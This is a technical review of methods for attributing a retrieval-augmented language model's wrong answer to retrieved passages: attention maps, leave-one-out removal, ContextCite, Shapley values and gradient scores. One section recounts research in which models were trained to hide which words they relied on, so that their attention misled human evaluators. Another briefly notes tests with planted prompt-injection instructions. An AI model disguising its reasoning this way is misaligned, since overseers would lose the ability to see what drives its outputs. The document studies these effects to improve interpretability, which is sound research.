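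| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from a trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model did better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself on all four datasets, although the gain on short reviews was tiny. The LSTM's weights evidently contain information about which words are relevant to the task. This doesn't show that they explain a given prediction, because weights that mark the relevant words would help the simple model even if the LSTM used those words through some other mechanism.

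The adversary in the last row is a whole model that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to copy the original's predictions while keeping its attention as far from the original's as possible. This removes the freedom to pick new weights for each text. Such models do exist. On long reviews, one had an average divergence of 0.405 from the original weights, an F1 score of 0.906 against the original's 0.902, and predictions that differed by only 0.014 on average. But it was harder to push the weights away than Jain and Wallace's results suggested, and the adversaries' weights were mostly poor guides for the simple model. (Anaemia was the exception, where Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary stayed closer to the original.)

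The two sides agreed on more than their papers' titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter write that their adversarial models should worry anyone who looks to attention for the single true explanation of a prediction. They disagree with Jain and Wallace about whether an explanation has to be unique.

### Training a model to hide what it reads

A model's own attention can also mislead. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, chose words that a model was supposed to ignore and added a penalty to its training:

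```
R = −λ · log(1 − m)
```

Here *m* is the total attention on the forbidden words and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when *m* is 0 and grows without limit as *m* approaches 1. The formula does not stop the model from using the words.

In one of their tasks, they appended the opening sentence of a random Wikipedia page to each film review as a distractor, then penalized attention to the review itself, the only part that could reveal whether the reviewer liked the film. Before the penalty, BERT, an early transformer, gave the review 59.0% of its attention, averaged over heads, and classified 90.8% of the reviews correctly. After training with the penalty, it gave the review less than 0.01% of its attention and still classified 90.9% correctly. A version that never saw the reviews got 50.4%, about chance. An investigator who trusted the new attention weights would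 have wrongly concluded that the model was ignoring the review.

Smaller models did this less well. On the same task, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to about 61%. It had no difficulty on some other tasks, and Pruthi and colleagues found one way it got around the penalty. They trained an LSTM to identify a person's gender from a biography while penalising attention to the pronouns, then set the attention on the pronouns to zero. It still got over 99% right, because the recurrent layer had already copied the information into neighbouring words. A model without a recurrent layer dropped to about 50% in the same test. That model had kept its accuracy under the penalty by making the pronouns' vectors longer, so that even a tiny attention weight had an effect.

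Experiments with models trained to disguise their attention show that a passage can determine a transformer's answer while receiving almost no attention. Ordinary retrieval systems don't use such models, so the result doesn't estimate how often attention maps mislead in practice.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Much of the dispute comes from using "explanation" in two senses. A plausible explanation is one that people find convincing, and a faithful one reflects what actually produced the model's output. AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020) imagines an AI system that explains a prediction by saying that the god of thunder is angry. That explanation is implausible, but if the system based its predictions on that belief, it would be faithful, and the developers would need to know about it.

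Attention maps pose the opposite risk. Attributing the wrong date to P2 is just as plausible in case B, where P2 made almost no difference, as in case A.

Pruthi and colleagues tested whether manipulated attention can mislead people. They showed three graduate students biographies, a model's guess at whether each person was a physician or a surgeon, and highlighting that showed the model's attention. The students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the original attention and 0% when they saw the manipulated attention, although both models relied partly on gender and were about equally accurate. They rated the manipulated highlights 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness and the originals 3.00. Three people is a very small sample, but the shift was large.

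Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that Jain and Wallace's results don't undermine work on plausible explanations, since a convincing account doesn't have to be the only one. That is fair, but plausibility is little help to someone repairing a retrieval system. If the attention map is convincing but wrong, they will filter out P2 and the error will remain.

Faithfulness needs a testable definition. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes two conditions. Scores must predict the effects of a stated set of interventions to within some tolerance, and the interventions must put the model only into states that its training covered. Suppose we want a rule that uses the Eiffel Tower map to predict the effect of deleting P2. The map is the same in cases A and B, so the rule must predict the same effect for both, but deleting P2 moved the margin by 4.0 in case A and by 0.1 in case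 B. The best single prediction is 2.05, which is wrong by 1.95 in each case, more than twice the margin the model started with.

The condition about training counts against adversarial attention, because the models in Jain and Wallace's experiments were not trained with the substitute weights. Deleting a passage usually departs less from training. Many retrieval systems return different numbers of passages for different questions, so a prompt with two passages looks much like a prompt with three.

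### Can attention be a cause at all?

In *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) argued that the experiments could never have settled the question. They used the philosopher James Woodward's account of causal explanation, in which we show that one thing causes another by changing the first while holding other relevant variables fixed. They called such a change surgical. Attention weights depend on everything the network computed before them, and the experiments altered the weights without controlling the rest of the system. They concluded that attention can't causally explain a neural network's output, and recommended that researchers look for other kinds of explanation.

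The position of Grimsley and colleagues seems too strong. A programmer can set a single weight in a running network and leave every earlier value unchanged. The later values must change, because the effect on the output travels through them. If we froze every step between a cause and its effect, we would find no causation anywhere. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* takes the opposite view from Grimsley and colleagues, and treats systematic changes to a model's components as the way to build a causal account of it.

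Grimsley and colleagues make a good point that changing an attention weight by hand may reveal little about the words beyond the effect of the weight itself, because the network computes both the weights and the vectors from the same words. Finding out how P2 affects the model requires changing P2.

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, reached a similar view on practical grounds. People who use attention as an explanation are usually the model's developers, and they usually want to know which input words mattered most for a prediction. Input saliency methods, which include gradients and the deletion of words, are designed to measure this. They cover the whole computation from input to output, whereas an attention weight describes one point in the middle, where the vectors may already contain information from other words. Bastings and Filippova also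 ask why researchers who judge attention by its agreement with gradients don't simply use the gradients, which take only one line of code and one backward pass to compute.

They don't dismiss research on attention itself, such as studies of what particular heads do. They also don't think saliency methods are always right, because deleting words can produce text unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone.

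### From one attention layer to a thousand heads

The debate did not produce a verdict. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) still introduced readers to it as a debate, and *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes it as extensive. By then the models had changed. Decoders such as Llama-3.1-8B depend on attention instead of a recurrent network.

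One of Wiegreffe and Pinter's objections was their finding that some classifiers hardly needed attention. This mostly doesn't apply to decoders, which can't work without it. Bastings and Filippova cite a similar contrast between tasks, in which random weights barely affected text classifiers but equal weights badly damaged translation models. Decoders therefore need attention as a whole, but this doesn't show that a particular attention map identifies the passage responsible for an error.

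The mixing problem also occurs in decoders, but differently. A bidirectional LSTM can put information from any word into any vector. In a decoder, information only moves forwards, so attention on P3 or the question may pick up P2's content indirectly, but attention on P1 never does. A researcher can also cut a chosen link between tokens in a decoder, because every link is an attention weight.

Averaging makes the new maps worse evidence than the old ones in one respect. The 2019 papers tested the weights their models used to make predictions. The 0.40 on P2 is an average over 1,024 heads, and the model never uses that number. Adversarial weights would presumably also be easier to find, since an optimizer could adjust every head at every position.

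Some researchers have started running such tests on decoders. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) evaluates methods for finding which earlier parts of a model's written reasoning led to a later part. For each method, it ranks the earlier parts, removes up to 20% of them from the top, and records how far the log-probability of the later part falls. The design is close to Serrano and Smith's but uses a continuous measure instead of a flipped decision.

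Dangal and Shakya (2026) address the 2019 debate directly in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. They measured how quickly average attention falls with distance in several small decoders of up to 3.2 billion parameters. A token 80 positions back received 92% less attention than one five positions back in GPT-2, and 82% less in OPT-1.3B. They then gave the models four similar statements with invented names, separated by filler text, and checked whether each model ranked the right name above the three distractors. How quickly a model's attention fell did not predict how well it did. In a separate experiment, raising attention to function words changed little. They conclude that average attention describes a model's behaviour without determining it. A comparison across so few models is weak evidence for that, since the models differ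 in many other ways.

The interventions by Nguyen and Salim and by Huynh and colleagues are more informative because they acted on attention to the misleading material. In both studies, weakening or blocking the answer's own attention to that material usually improved accuracy only slightly, if at all.

### Blaming P2

Someone who looks at the Eiffel Tower map might say that the model attended to P2, so P2 misled it. This infers dependence from attention, and Jain and Wallace's comparison with leave-one-out bears most directly on that inference. In their recurrent models, a larger attention weight made a larger removal effect only somewhat more likely. Serrano and Smith's results suggest that even the most attended item will often be dispensable, as P2 is in case B. This may happen less often in retrieval than in classification, because a date may appear in only one passage, while a review's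 sentiment is spread throughout the text.

Adversarial attention has less bearing on P2 than its place in the debate suggests. Finding different weights that still produced 1958 would be evidence against this exact attention pattern being necessary. P2 could still have caused the error, because its date might have reached the answer position through the question's tokens.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's results with frozen weights indicate that trained attention tends to find words that matter for the task, so it is sensible to use the attention map as a lead and test P2 before P3. It would be a mistake to rule out P3 because its attention weight is only 0.05, since Pruthi and colleagues' models relied on words with far less. There is no need to guess about either passage, since testing all three takes only three extra runs.

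## Removing or replacing the passage

Those extra runs need only the prompt and a way to score the answer. The investigator runs the full prompt once, then once without P1, once without P2 and once without P3, and changes nothing else. In case A, where the wrong date depends on P2, the results might look like this (all numbers invented, as before):

| Prompt | Margin | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|
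| All three passages | +0.8 | |
| Without P1 (right date) | +2.6 | −1.8 |
| Without P2 (distractor) | −3.2 | +4.0 |
| Without P3 (unrelated) | +0.9 | −0.1 |

The removal effect of a passage is the margin with the passage minus the margin without it. P2's effect is positive because P2 pushed the model towards 1958, and P1's is negative because P1 pushed the model away from it.

Most research on this test uses the log-probability of the model's answer in place of the margin. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the leave-one-out score of a passage *s* as:

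```
effect(s) = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without s)
```

R is the model's response, Q is the question, and C is the retrieved text. Scoring *k* passages takes *k* + 1 runs. If we count only the two dates, P2's score is 2.87 in case A and 0.03 in case B, where the model had learned the false date in training.

The two measures can give different results when the model is very confident. If deleting P2 lowered the margin from +8.0 to +4.0, the removal effect would still be 4.0, but the log-probability of 1958 would fall by only 0.02, because the model would remain almost certain of it. The margin is therefore the better measure for confident errors.

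*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sources that cause a statement from sources that support it. A distractor typically causes a statement without supporting it. P2 never says that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1958, so a method that looks for supporting text would not flag it, but a removal test would.

### Rescoring the answer or generating a new one

An investigator can compare the runs by rescoring the original answer or by generating a new one. Rescoring means feeding the original answer to the model after the shortened prompt and reading off the probability of each token. It takes one pass per deletion and no sampling. Generating a new answer from the shortened prompt is slower, but it shows what a user would see, including answers that nobody thought to score, such as a third date or a refusal.

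Comparing generated answers can also miss small effects. Suppose the model samples its answers and gives 1958 about 70% of the time. With 20 answers from each prompt, the difference between the two prompts' shares of 1958 has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so case B's drop from 69% to 67% would be too small to detect.

When rescoring is averaged over a long answer, a passage's effect can look small. If the answer is a ten-token sentence and only the date depends on P2, a score of 2.87 becomes 0.29 per token. ContextCite avoids this by scoring one chosen statement, given the prompt and whatever the model wrote before it.

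Whether the model generates a new answer for each prompt or the answer text is held fixed also affects how often a harmless passage is flagged as a distractor. In *The Laws of Context Allocation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) set a threshold that 95% of passages retrieved for unrelated questions fell below, then applied it to passages that were about the right question but did not contain an answer. When the model generated its own answer for each prompt, up to 37% of these passages exceeded the threshold. When the answer text was fixed, the rate was close to the intended 5%. They attribute the difference to longer and more hedged answers in prompts with more passages. They also note that some of the 37% may be correct detections, because under free generation such a passage may have influenced the answer, as a distractor does.

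### When the model reasons before it answers

Suppose the model first writes "the tower opened in 1958" in its reasoning and then gives 1958 as its answer. If the investigator deletes P2 but keeps the reasoning, the answer's score will barely change, because the reasoning still contains the date. This measures only P2's direct effect on the answer, given that reasoning. To measure P2's total effect, the investigator has to delete it, let the model reason again many times and count how often it still answers 1958.

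Another option, which takes less compute, is to score the reasoning step in which 1958 first appears. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* does this for every step. It removes each unit of the prompt and of the reasoning in turn, measures how the log-probability of every later unit changes, and fits a linear model to the changes. For a prompt of 4 units and 30 reasoning steps, scoring every step takes 34 extra passes. The results might show that P2 had a large effect on the step that introduced 1958, and that this step had a large effect on the answer.

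The method explains one piece of reasoning that the model has already written. Without P2, the model might have reached 1958 some other way, and only sampling new reasoning with P2 removed would show this. This takes far more compute, since the model has to write out every sample in full.

### What to put in the passage's place

Deleting P2 changes more than the content of the prompt. The prompt gets shorter, P3 moves closer to P1, and if the passages carry numbers, passage 3 may become passage 2. Position affects accuracy, as Zhang and colleagues found, so part of a removal effect could come from the move. Other replacements avoid some of these side effects and test slightly different things:

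| In place of P2 | What it tests | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Whether the error needs P2 | Later text moves up |
| Neutral text of the same length | The same, with positions unchanged | The text may be unlike anything a retriever returns |
| A random passage | Whether P2 does more harm than other passages | The new passage may distract the model too |
| P2 with its date changed to 1964 | Whether the date came from P2 | The new date may clash with the model's memory |

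Liu, Wang and colleagues compared deleting passages with replacing them with neutral text of the same length, and kept every passage's label the same so that renumbering could not affect the result. The two methods gave almost identical results as the number of passages grew. Results that are similar on average can still differ on a single prompt, so someone diagnosing one error should run both. Deleting an unrelated passage also gives a rough estimate of the side effects of deletion. In case A, deleting P3 moved the margin by 0.1, compared with 4.0 for P2.

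Irrelevant filler seems to do little harm. In *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems*, Or (2026) placed a passage containing the right answer in the middle of irrelevant synthetic text, and the success rates of four models fell by less than one percentage point. Real passages are a riskier replacement because off-topic ones made the model in *In RAG We Trust?* decline every question.

In another test, Or replaced the right answer in each passage with a made-up one and measured the probability of the original answer, without letting the models reason first. The original answer still had an average probability above 5% per token in 33% to 47% of cases, depending on the model. Or interprets these as cases in which the model overrode the passage, but a model could meet the 5% threshold while strongly preferring the made-up answer. A model's memory can evidently still affect its output when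 the passage is changed, so if P2's date were changed, the margin between 1964 and 1958 would be more informative than the answer alone.

A researcher with access to the model's internals can also leave P2 where it is and block attention to it.

### Two passages with the same wrong date

Now suppose that P3 is a second page about Tokyo Tower, and that it also says 1958. P1 stays in the prompt throughout.

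| Wrong-date passages in the prompt | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| P2 and P3 | +0.8 | 1958 |
| P3 only | +0.7 | 1958 |
| P2 only | +0.7 | 1958 |
| Neither | −3.2 | 1889 |

In leave-one-out tests, removing either passage has an effect of 0.1, but removing both has an effect of 4.0. An investigator who removed only one passage at a time would see the same +0.7 as in case B and might conclude that the model had memorized the wrong date. Removing both passages distinguishes the two cases, because the error then disappears, whereas in case B it would remain.

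Repeated facts are common in retrieved text, because passages that resemble the same question often say the same thing. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, checked 420 questions from two benchmarks on long documents with charts and tables. In one of the benchmarks, which gives the model 15 candidate passages and images per question, some required fact had more than one supporting candidate in 52% of questions. They then took questions that models had answered correctly, masked the annotated source of the fact, and recorded how often the right answer survived:

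| Model | Annotated source masked, copies left | Every known copy masked | Annotated source masked, no copies exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.9% | 30.8% | 20.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8% | 53.1% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76.0% | 20.0% | 11.4% |

The first two columns rest on only 25 to 32 questions per model, but the drop is large in all four. An investigator who masked only the annotated source would have wrongly concluded, for 41% to 56% of these answers, that the model didn't depend on the fact. Some answers stayed the same when every known copy was gone, perhaps because the model remembered the fact or guessed. These answers were correct, but a model should also be able to keep giving a wrong date that appears in two passages when only one of them is masked.

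The obvious remedy is to remove all the copies together. Yuan and colleagues did this with copies found by a program, which closed 78% of the gap between masking one source and masking every annotated one. With three passages, a text search for "1958" is enough to find the candidates. Removing every copy shows that the answer depends on the date being in the prompt, but not which copy the model used. Yuan and colleagues point out that no combination of removals can show that when either copy would have been enough.

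Leave-one-out can also assign too much blame. If the model made the mistake only when both P2 and P3 were present, because P2 gave the date and P3 encouraged the confusion between the towers, deleting either one would correct the answer. Each would then get the full effect of 4.0, so the scores would add up to twice the actual change.

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, treat low scores for repeated text as desirable. Their score measures how much information a passage carries about the output that the rest of the prompt does not, so that repeating an instruction doesn't make it look more important. They give the example of someone who hears the same directions from A and then from B, and argue that A should get most of the credit and B almost none. But by their own corollary, two exact duplicates both score zero,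 so if the passage that supplied 1958 appeared twice, the score would identify neither copy as the source.

Turning the scores into shares does not help either. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a rule for deciding whether an answer came from the context or from memory. The rule keeps only the positive leave-one-out scores, divides each by their total, and attributes the answer to the context if any passage has at least an equal share. In case B, P2's score is tiny, but if it is the only positive one, its share is 100%. The rule would then attribute an error to the context even though the model makes the same error without the context.

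### Random subsets and a fitted line

ContextCite removes many passages at a time. Its steps are:

1. Split the retrieved text into sources, usually sentences.
2. Pick a random subset, keeping each source with probability one half, and delete the rest.
3. Compute the probability *p* that the model gives its original response with the shortened text, and convert it to log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for as many subsets as the budget allows.
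5. Fit a linear model that predicts the converted value from which sources were present. The weight on each source is its score.

The conversion in step 3 puts probabilities on an unbounded scale, which suits a linear model better. When only two answers are possible, the converted value equals the margin. The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero, because usually only a few sentences matter. In one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, two of the text's 98 sentences accounted for nearly all of the response, and 32 subsets were enough to find them.

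In the example with two wrong dates, fitting a linear model to all four rows of the table (without the LASSO penalty) gives P2 and P3 a weight of 2.0 each. This is an improvement on 0.1, because both passages now look responsible. But when only one of them is present, the model predicts a margin of −0.25, which would mean a correct answer. The true margin is +0.7, and the answer is still wrong. The prediction is wrong because a linear model assumes that each passage adds the same amount whatever else is in the prompt, and duplicates violate that assumption.

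Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with leave-one-out, gradients, text similarity and attention on three datasets. With 32 subsets of the context, ContextCite generally matched or beat them all. But one of the two measures was how well the scores predicted the effect of deleting random subsets, which is close to what ContextCite is fitted to do. In a more convincing test, they planted the cause themselves by inserting instructions designed to hijack the model's response. ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. Ordinary distractors are probably harder to find because they aren't written to control the output.

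### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Here, the prompt starts with neither P2 nor P3, and the passages are added one at a time. A passage's Shapley value is the change in the margin when it is added, averaged over every possible order. Adding P2 before P3 moves the margin by 3.9, from −3.2 to +0.7, while adding it after P3 moves the margin by 0.1. P2's Shapley value is therefore 2.0, and so is P3's.

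The two values add up to the full change of 4.0. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) explains that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four standard axioms. Three of them require that the values add up to the total, that documents which contribute equally get equal values, and that a document which never adds anything gets zero. These properties are good for dividing the total change among documents, but a document's value doesn't predict the effect of deleting it. P2 has a value of 2.0, but deleting it moves the margin by 0.1.

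In this example the Shapley values equal ContextCite's weights. With more passages the two can differ, because ContextCite's random subsets mostly contain about half of the passages, while Shapley values give every subset size the same weight.

Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because *k* passages have 2^*k* subsets. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that exact computation is feasible only for small numbers of documents. It also acknowledges that one step of its method assumes that documents are independent, which is unrealistic when they are retrieved for the same question. Sampling random orders of the passages takes less computation. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) compared sampled Shapley values with leave-one-out, using the same scoring model for both. Leave-one-out was faster but less robust when supporting sentences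 had duplicates.

*MaxShapley* (2025) reduces the computation differently. It breaks an answer into key points, scores how well each source supports each point, and counts only the best source for each point. This makes exact Shapley values easy to compute. But the scores measure support, not what the model used, so P2 could get a low score for 1958 because its text is about a different tower.

### Fewer or cheaper runs

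AttriBoT speeds up leave-one-out. Deleting a passage doesn't change the model's computations for any token before it, so a program can store those computations and reuse them. This saves about half the computation without changing the scores. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel also delete whole paragraphs first, then test single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered. They can also have a smaller model from the same family score the larger model's answer. Combining these methods made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster in some tests with models of about 70 billion parameters.

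Both approximations can miss the cause of an error. If P2 and P3 repeat each other, deleting either one alone will have little effect, and the program may rule out both before it tests their sentences. The smaller model may also lack the larger one's false memory. In case B, the test would then attribute to P2 an error that the larger model makes even without it.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, propose ARC-JSD, which also deletes one sentence at a time. At each position in the fixed response, it compares the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens with and without the sentence, then adds up the differences. They report an average gain of about 10.7% over other methods, including ContextCite, in how often the top-ranked sentence was the annotated evidence. ARC-JSD measures the differences with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is never negative,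 so P1 and P2 could both score highly even though removing P1 makes 1958 more likely and removing P2 makes it less likely. To explain an error, an investigator would also have to check whether removing a passage made the answer more or less likely.

Their comparison also overstates how much more compute ContextCite needs than ARC-JSD. For a text of 94 sentences, about the average on one of their datasets, their formula gives ContextCite with 256 subsets roughly 7.5 times the compute of ARC-JSD. But each ContextCite run reads only about half of the text, while each ARC-JSD run reads nearly all of it, so the ratio is about 1.4 when measured by the amount of text read.

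*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) estimates every leave-one-out score with a number of runs that doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. The method gives each token a variable between 0 (fully present) and 1 (absent), which controls how strongly the attention to that token is masked. The score of the answer is then a smooth function of these variables. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives there, predicts how the score would change if any one variable were set to 1. The method estimates the expansion's higher-order terms by changing all the variables at once in random combinations, so each run gives information about every token.

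For an error of ε, the method needs on the order of √log(1/ε)/ε runs, and Liaw and colleagues prove that no method with the same kind of access to the model can do better. Ignoring the constant factor, that is about 15 runs for an error of 0.1 and 215 for an error of 0.01. Each run takes more computation than an ordinary pass because it also computes derivatives. The guarantee holds only if the terms of the expansion shrink fast enough. They found shrinkage consistent with this in Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, on a small retrieval task. The method estimates leave-one-out scores, so it would still assign almost no effect to each of P2 and P3.

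| Method | Runs for *k* sources | 3 passages | 98 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, ARC-JSD | *k* + 1 | 4 | 99 |
| ContextCite | Chosen in advance | 8 (every subset) | 32 to 256 |
| Shapley values, exact | 2^*k* | 8 | about 3 × 10^29 |
| Shapley values, 50 random orders | about 50*k* | not needed | about 4,900 |
| Sketching | Depends on the error allowed | not needed | the same for any length |

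With three passages, eight runs cover every combination, and the investigator can compute any of these scores exactly. Ten passages would take 1,024 runs, which is still practical for investigating one important error if the answer is short. The approximations are mainly useful for long texts, or for systems that need to check every answer.

### Do removal effects find the right passages?

Liu, Wang and colleagues tested leave-one-out on prompts where they knew which passages contained an answer. Each prompt had two such passages, with different correct answers, and padding that brought the total to as many as 24 passages. They measured how well each method separated the answer passages from the padding using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen answer passage scores higher than a randomly chosen padding passage. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

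When the padding came from unrelated questions, simple measures of similarity to the question did best. With 24 passages, word overlap (the standard search formula BM25) and embedding similarity, which compares texts by their meaning, both had AUCs close to 1, while leave-one-out had 0.829. Liu, Wang and colleagues then used harder padding, passages about the same question that did not contain an answer. With three passages, word overlap fell to 0.444 and embedding similarity to 0.484, no better than chance. Leave-one-out scored 0.876 with three passages and 0.824 with 24, so the harder padding lowered its AUC by only about 0.01.

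The harder test is the relevant one for distractors. P2 resembles the question about as closely as P1 does, so a score based on resemblance can't show which one the model used.

Another test used prompts in which several passages contained the same answer, and measured the share of correct answers that appeared in the top-ranked passages. Leave-one-out covered 79.2%, which was 14.4 percentage points better than a random ranking. ContextCite was 10.5 points better than random, and word overlap was slightly worse than random. An answer counts as covered if any copy of it appears in the top-ranked passages, so leave-one-out's score doesn't suffer when it fails to spread credit among duplicates.

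The test has a weakness as evidence about distraction, because it treats every passage without an answer as one the model should not have used. If such a passage had misled the model, leave-one-out should give it a high score, but the test would count that score as a mistake. The test therefore validates leave-one-out for finding the passages behind correct answers, but may understate how well the method finds misleading ones.

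The baselines were word overlap, embedding similarity, ContextCite and replacement with neutral text, but not attention. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe a "dilution of attention" as prompts get wider, but they measured a decline in removal effects. They cite earlier work for the view that attention scores are unreliable, and their own experiment doesn't show whether an attention map would have been closer to leave-one-out or to word overlap.

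## Estimating a passage's effect from gradients and attention weights

Attention weights and gradients take much less compute to get than removal effects. The model already computes its attention weights as it answers, and one backward pass, from the output back to the input, gives the gradient for every token in the prompt, however many passages it contains. Either could predict the effect of removing a passage without measuring it directly, and several groups have checked such predictions against real removals.

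### Three scores from a gradient

Before its first layer, a model turns each token into an embedding, a vector that may have several thousand numbers. The gradient of an output with respect to an embedding lists how fast the output changes as each of those numbers changes slightly. There are three common ways to turn gradients into a score for a passage:

```
gradient norm        = Σ_t ‖∇_t f(x)‖
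gradient times input = Σ_t (x_t − b_t) · ∇_t f(x)
integrated gradients = Σ_t (x_t − b_t) · (average of ∇_t f on the line from b to x)
```

Here f is the output (the margin, for example), x_t is the embedding of token *t*, and ∇_t f is the gradient of f with respect to x_t. The baseline b_t is an embedding that represents the absence of content, such as a vector of zeros. Each sum is over the passage's tokens.

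The gradient norm measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the passage. It is never negative, so it can't show the direction of the passage's effect.

Gradient times input gives a score that can be positive or negative. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) describe it as a Taylor approximation, which extends the slope at the actual input in a straight line to the baseline. If the output were a linear function of the embeddings, the score would equal the exact effect of swapping the passage for its baseline. The same estimate is called attribution patching when it is applied to a model's internal components. The sketching method of Liaw and colleagues also uses the higher-order terms of the expansion.

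Integrated gradients runs a backward pass at several points between the baseline and the actual input and averages the gradients, so it takes more computation than a single backward pass.

### Saturation

The extra computation pays off when the slope at the actual input is unrepresentative. The standard illustration is a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat:

```
f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)
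```

With a baseline of 0, the scores are:

| | x = 0.5 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0.5 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 1 |
| Change in f when x is removed | 0.5 | 1 |

At x = 2 the gradient is 0, because a slightly larger or smaller x would leave the output at 1. But removing x would cut the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients correctly gives an effect of 1 because it averages the gradient along the line from 0 to 2, and the output rises over the first half of that line. The gradients at 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1.

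Scores based on the gradient of the log-probability also shrink when a model is almost certain of its answer. If only two dates are possible, the gradient of the log-probability of 1958 is the gradient of the margin multiplied by (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of 1958. At a margin of +8.0, this makes every score about 3,000 times smaller. The ranking of the passages doesn't change, but every score looks negligible, so the margin is the better choice, as it is for removal effects.

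The margin can itself saturate when two passages give the same wrong date. In the earlier example, the margin was −3.2 with neither passage, +0.7 with either one, and +0.8 with both. Suppose each passage could be faded in, and the margin rose steadily by 3.9 over the first passage's worth of text and by 0.1 over the second. With both passages fully present, gradient times input gives each of them 0.1, the same as leave-one-out. Integrated gradients, starting from neither, gives each of them 2.0, the average of 3.9 and 0.1, which is also their Shapley value.

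So integrated gradients isn't simply a more accurate estimate of the removal effect. It matches the removal effect for the single passage at x = 2, but for the duplicates it gives 2.0, while deleting one passage moves the margin by only 0.1. Its scores always add up to the total change from the baseline. Arora and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Bilodeau and colleagues that any linear attribution method with this property can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model would respond to local changes in its input.

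The result also depends on the baseline. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* applies integrated gradients to retrievers, and its tests of several baselines favoured replacing ordinary words with the token for an unknown word. It suggests checking the scores by dividing their sum by the actual change in output and seeing how far the ratio is from 1. Even if the ratio is exactly 1, the scores may still mislead, because points between a word and its baseline don't correspond to any text and the model may behave oddly there.

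That framework uses gradients only for the retriever. For the model that writes the answer, it uses Shapley values computed from removals, because language model architectures vary so much. In some set-ups, for more than 70% of queries, the answering model either ignored the retriever's top-ranked document or relied mainly on a lower-ranked one. An explanation of why the retriever chose P2 is therefore weak evidence of whether P2 affected the answer.

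### Scoring one answer against another

A gradient explains whatever output we take it from, and the logit of 1958 is usually the wrong choice. Much of the prompt raises that logit only because it makes the model more likely to answer with a year. Suppose gradient times input gives these scores in case A (the numbers are invented):

| | Logit of 1958 | Logit of 1889 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 (right date) | +0.9 | +2.4 | −1.5 |
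| P2 (distractor) | +3.1 | −0.2 | +3.3 |
| P3 (unrelated) | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| Question | +2.0 | +1.9 | +0.1 |

Going by the first column, the question is the second most important cause of the error, and P1 contributed to it too. In the last column, which is the difference between the other two, the question has almost no effect and P1 correctly appears as an influence against the error. The gradient of a difference between logits is the difference between their gradients, so we can compute the last column with one backward pass from the margin. Attention weights offer no equivalent, since a head has the same weights whichever pair of answers we compare.

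### MIRAGE

Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used this kind of contrast to add citations to RAG answers. Their method, MIRAGE, works in four steps:

1. For each token of the answer, compare the model's next-token probabilities with and without the retrieved documents, keeping the earlier part of the answer fixed. Flag the tokens whose probabilities shift most.
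2. For each flagged token, find the token that the model would have written without the documents.
3. Put the documents back and take the gradient of the flagged token's probability minus the alternative's. Keep the document tokens with the largest gradient norms, either the top three or the top 5%.
4. Cite the documents that those tokens come from.

The first step is to remove all the documents at once, which tests whether the model would write the same answer without them. A gradient alone can't show this. In case B the model would write 1958 with or without the passages, so removing them should cause little shift at the date. However, the usual threshold is the average shift across the answer plus one standard deviation, and some token will normally exceed that even if the documents hardly affected the answer.

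The third step discards the sign. P1 strongly lowers the contrast between 1958 and 1889, so it can have as large a gradient norm as P2, and MIRAGE might cite both. An investigator could fix this by using gradient times input.

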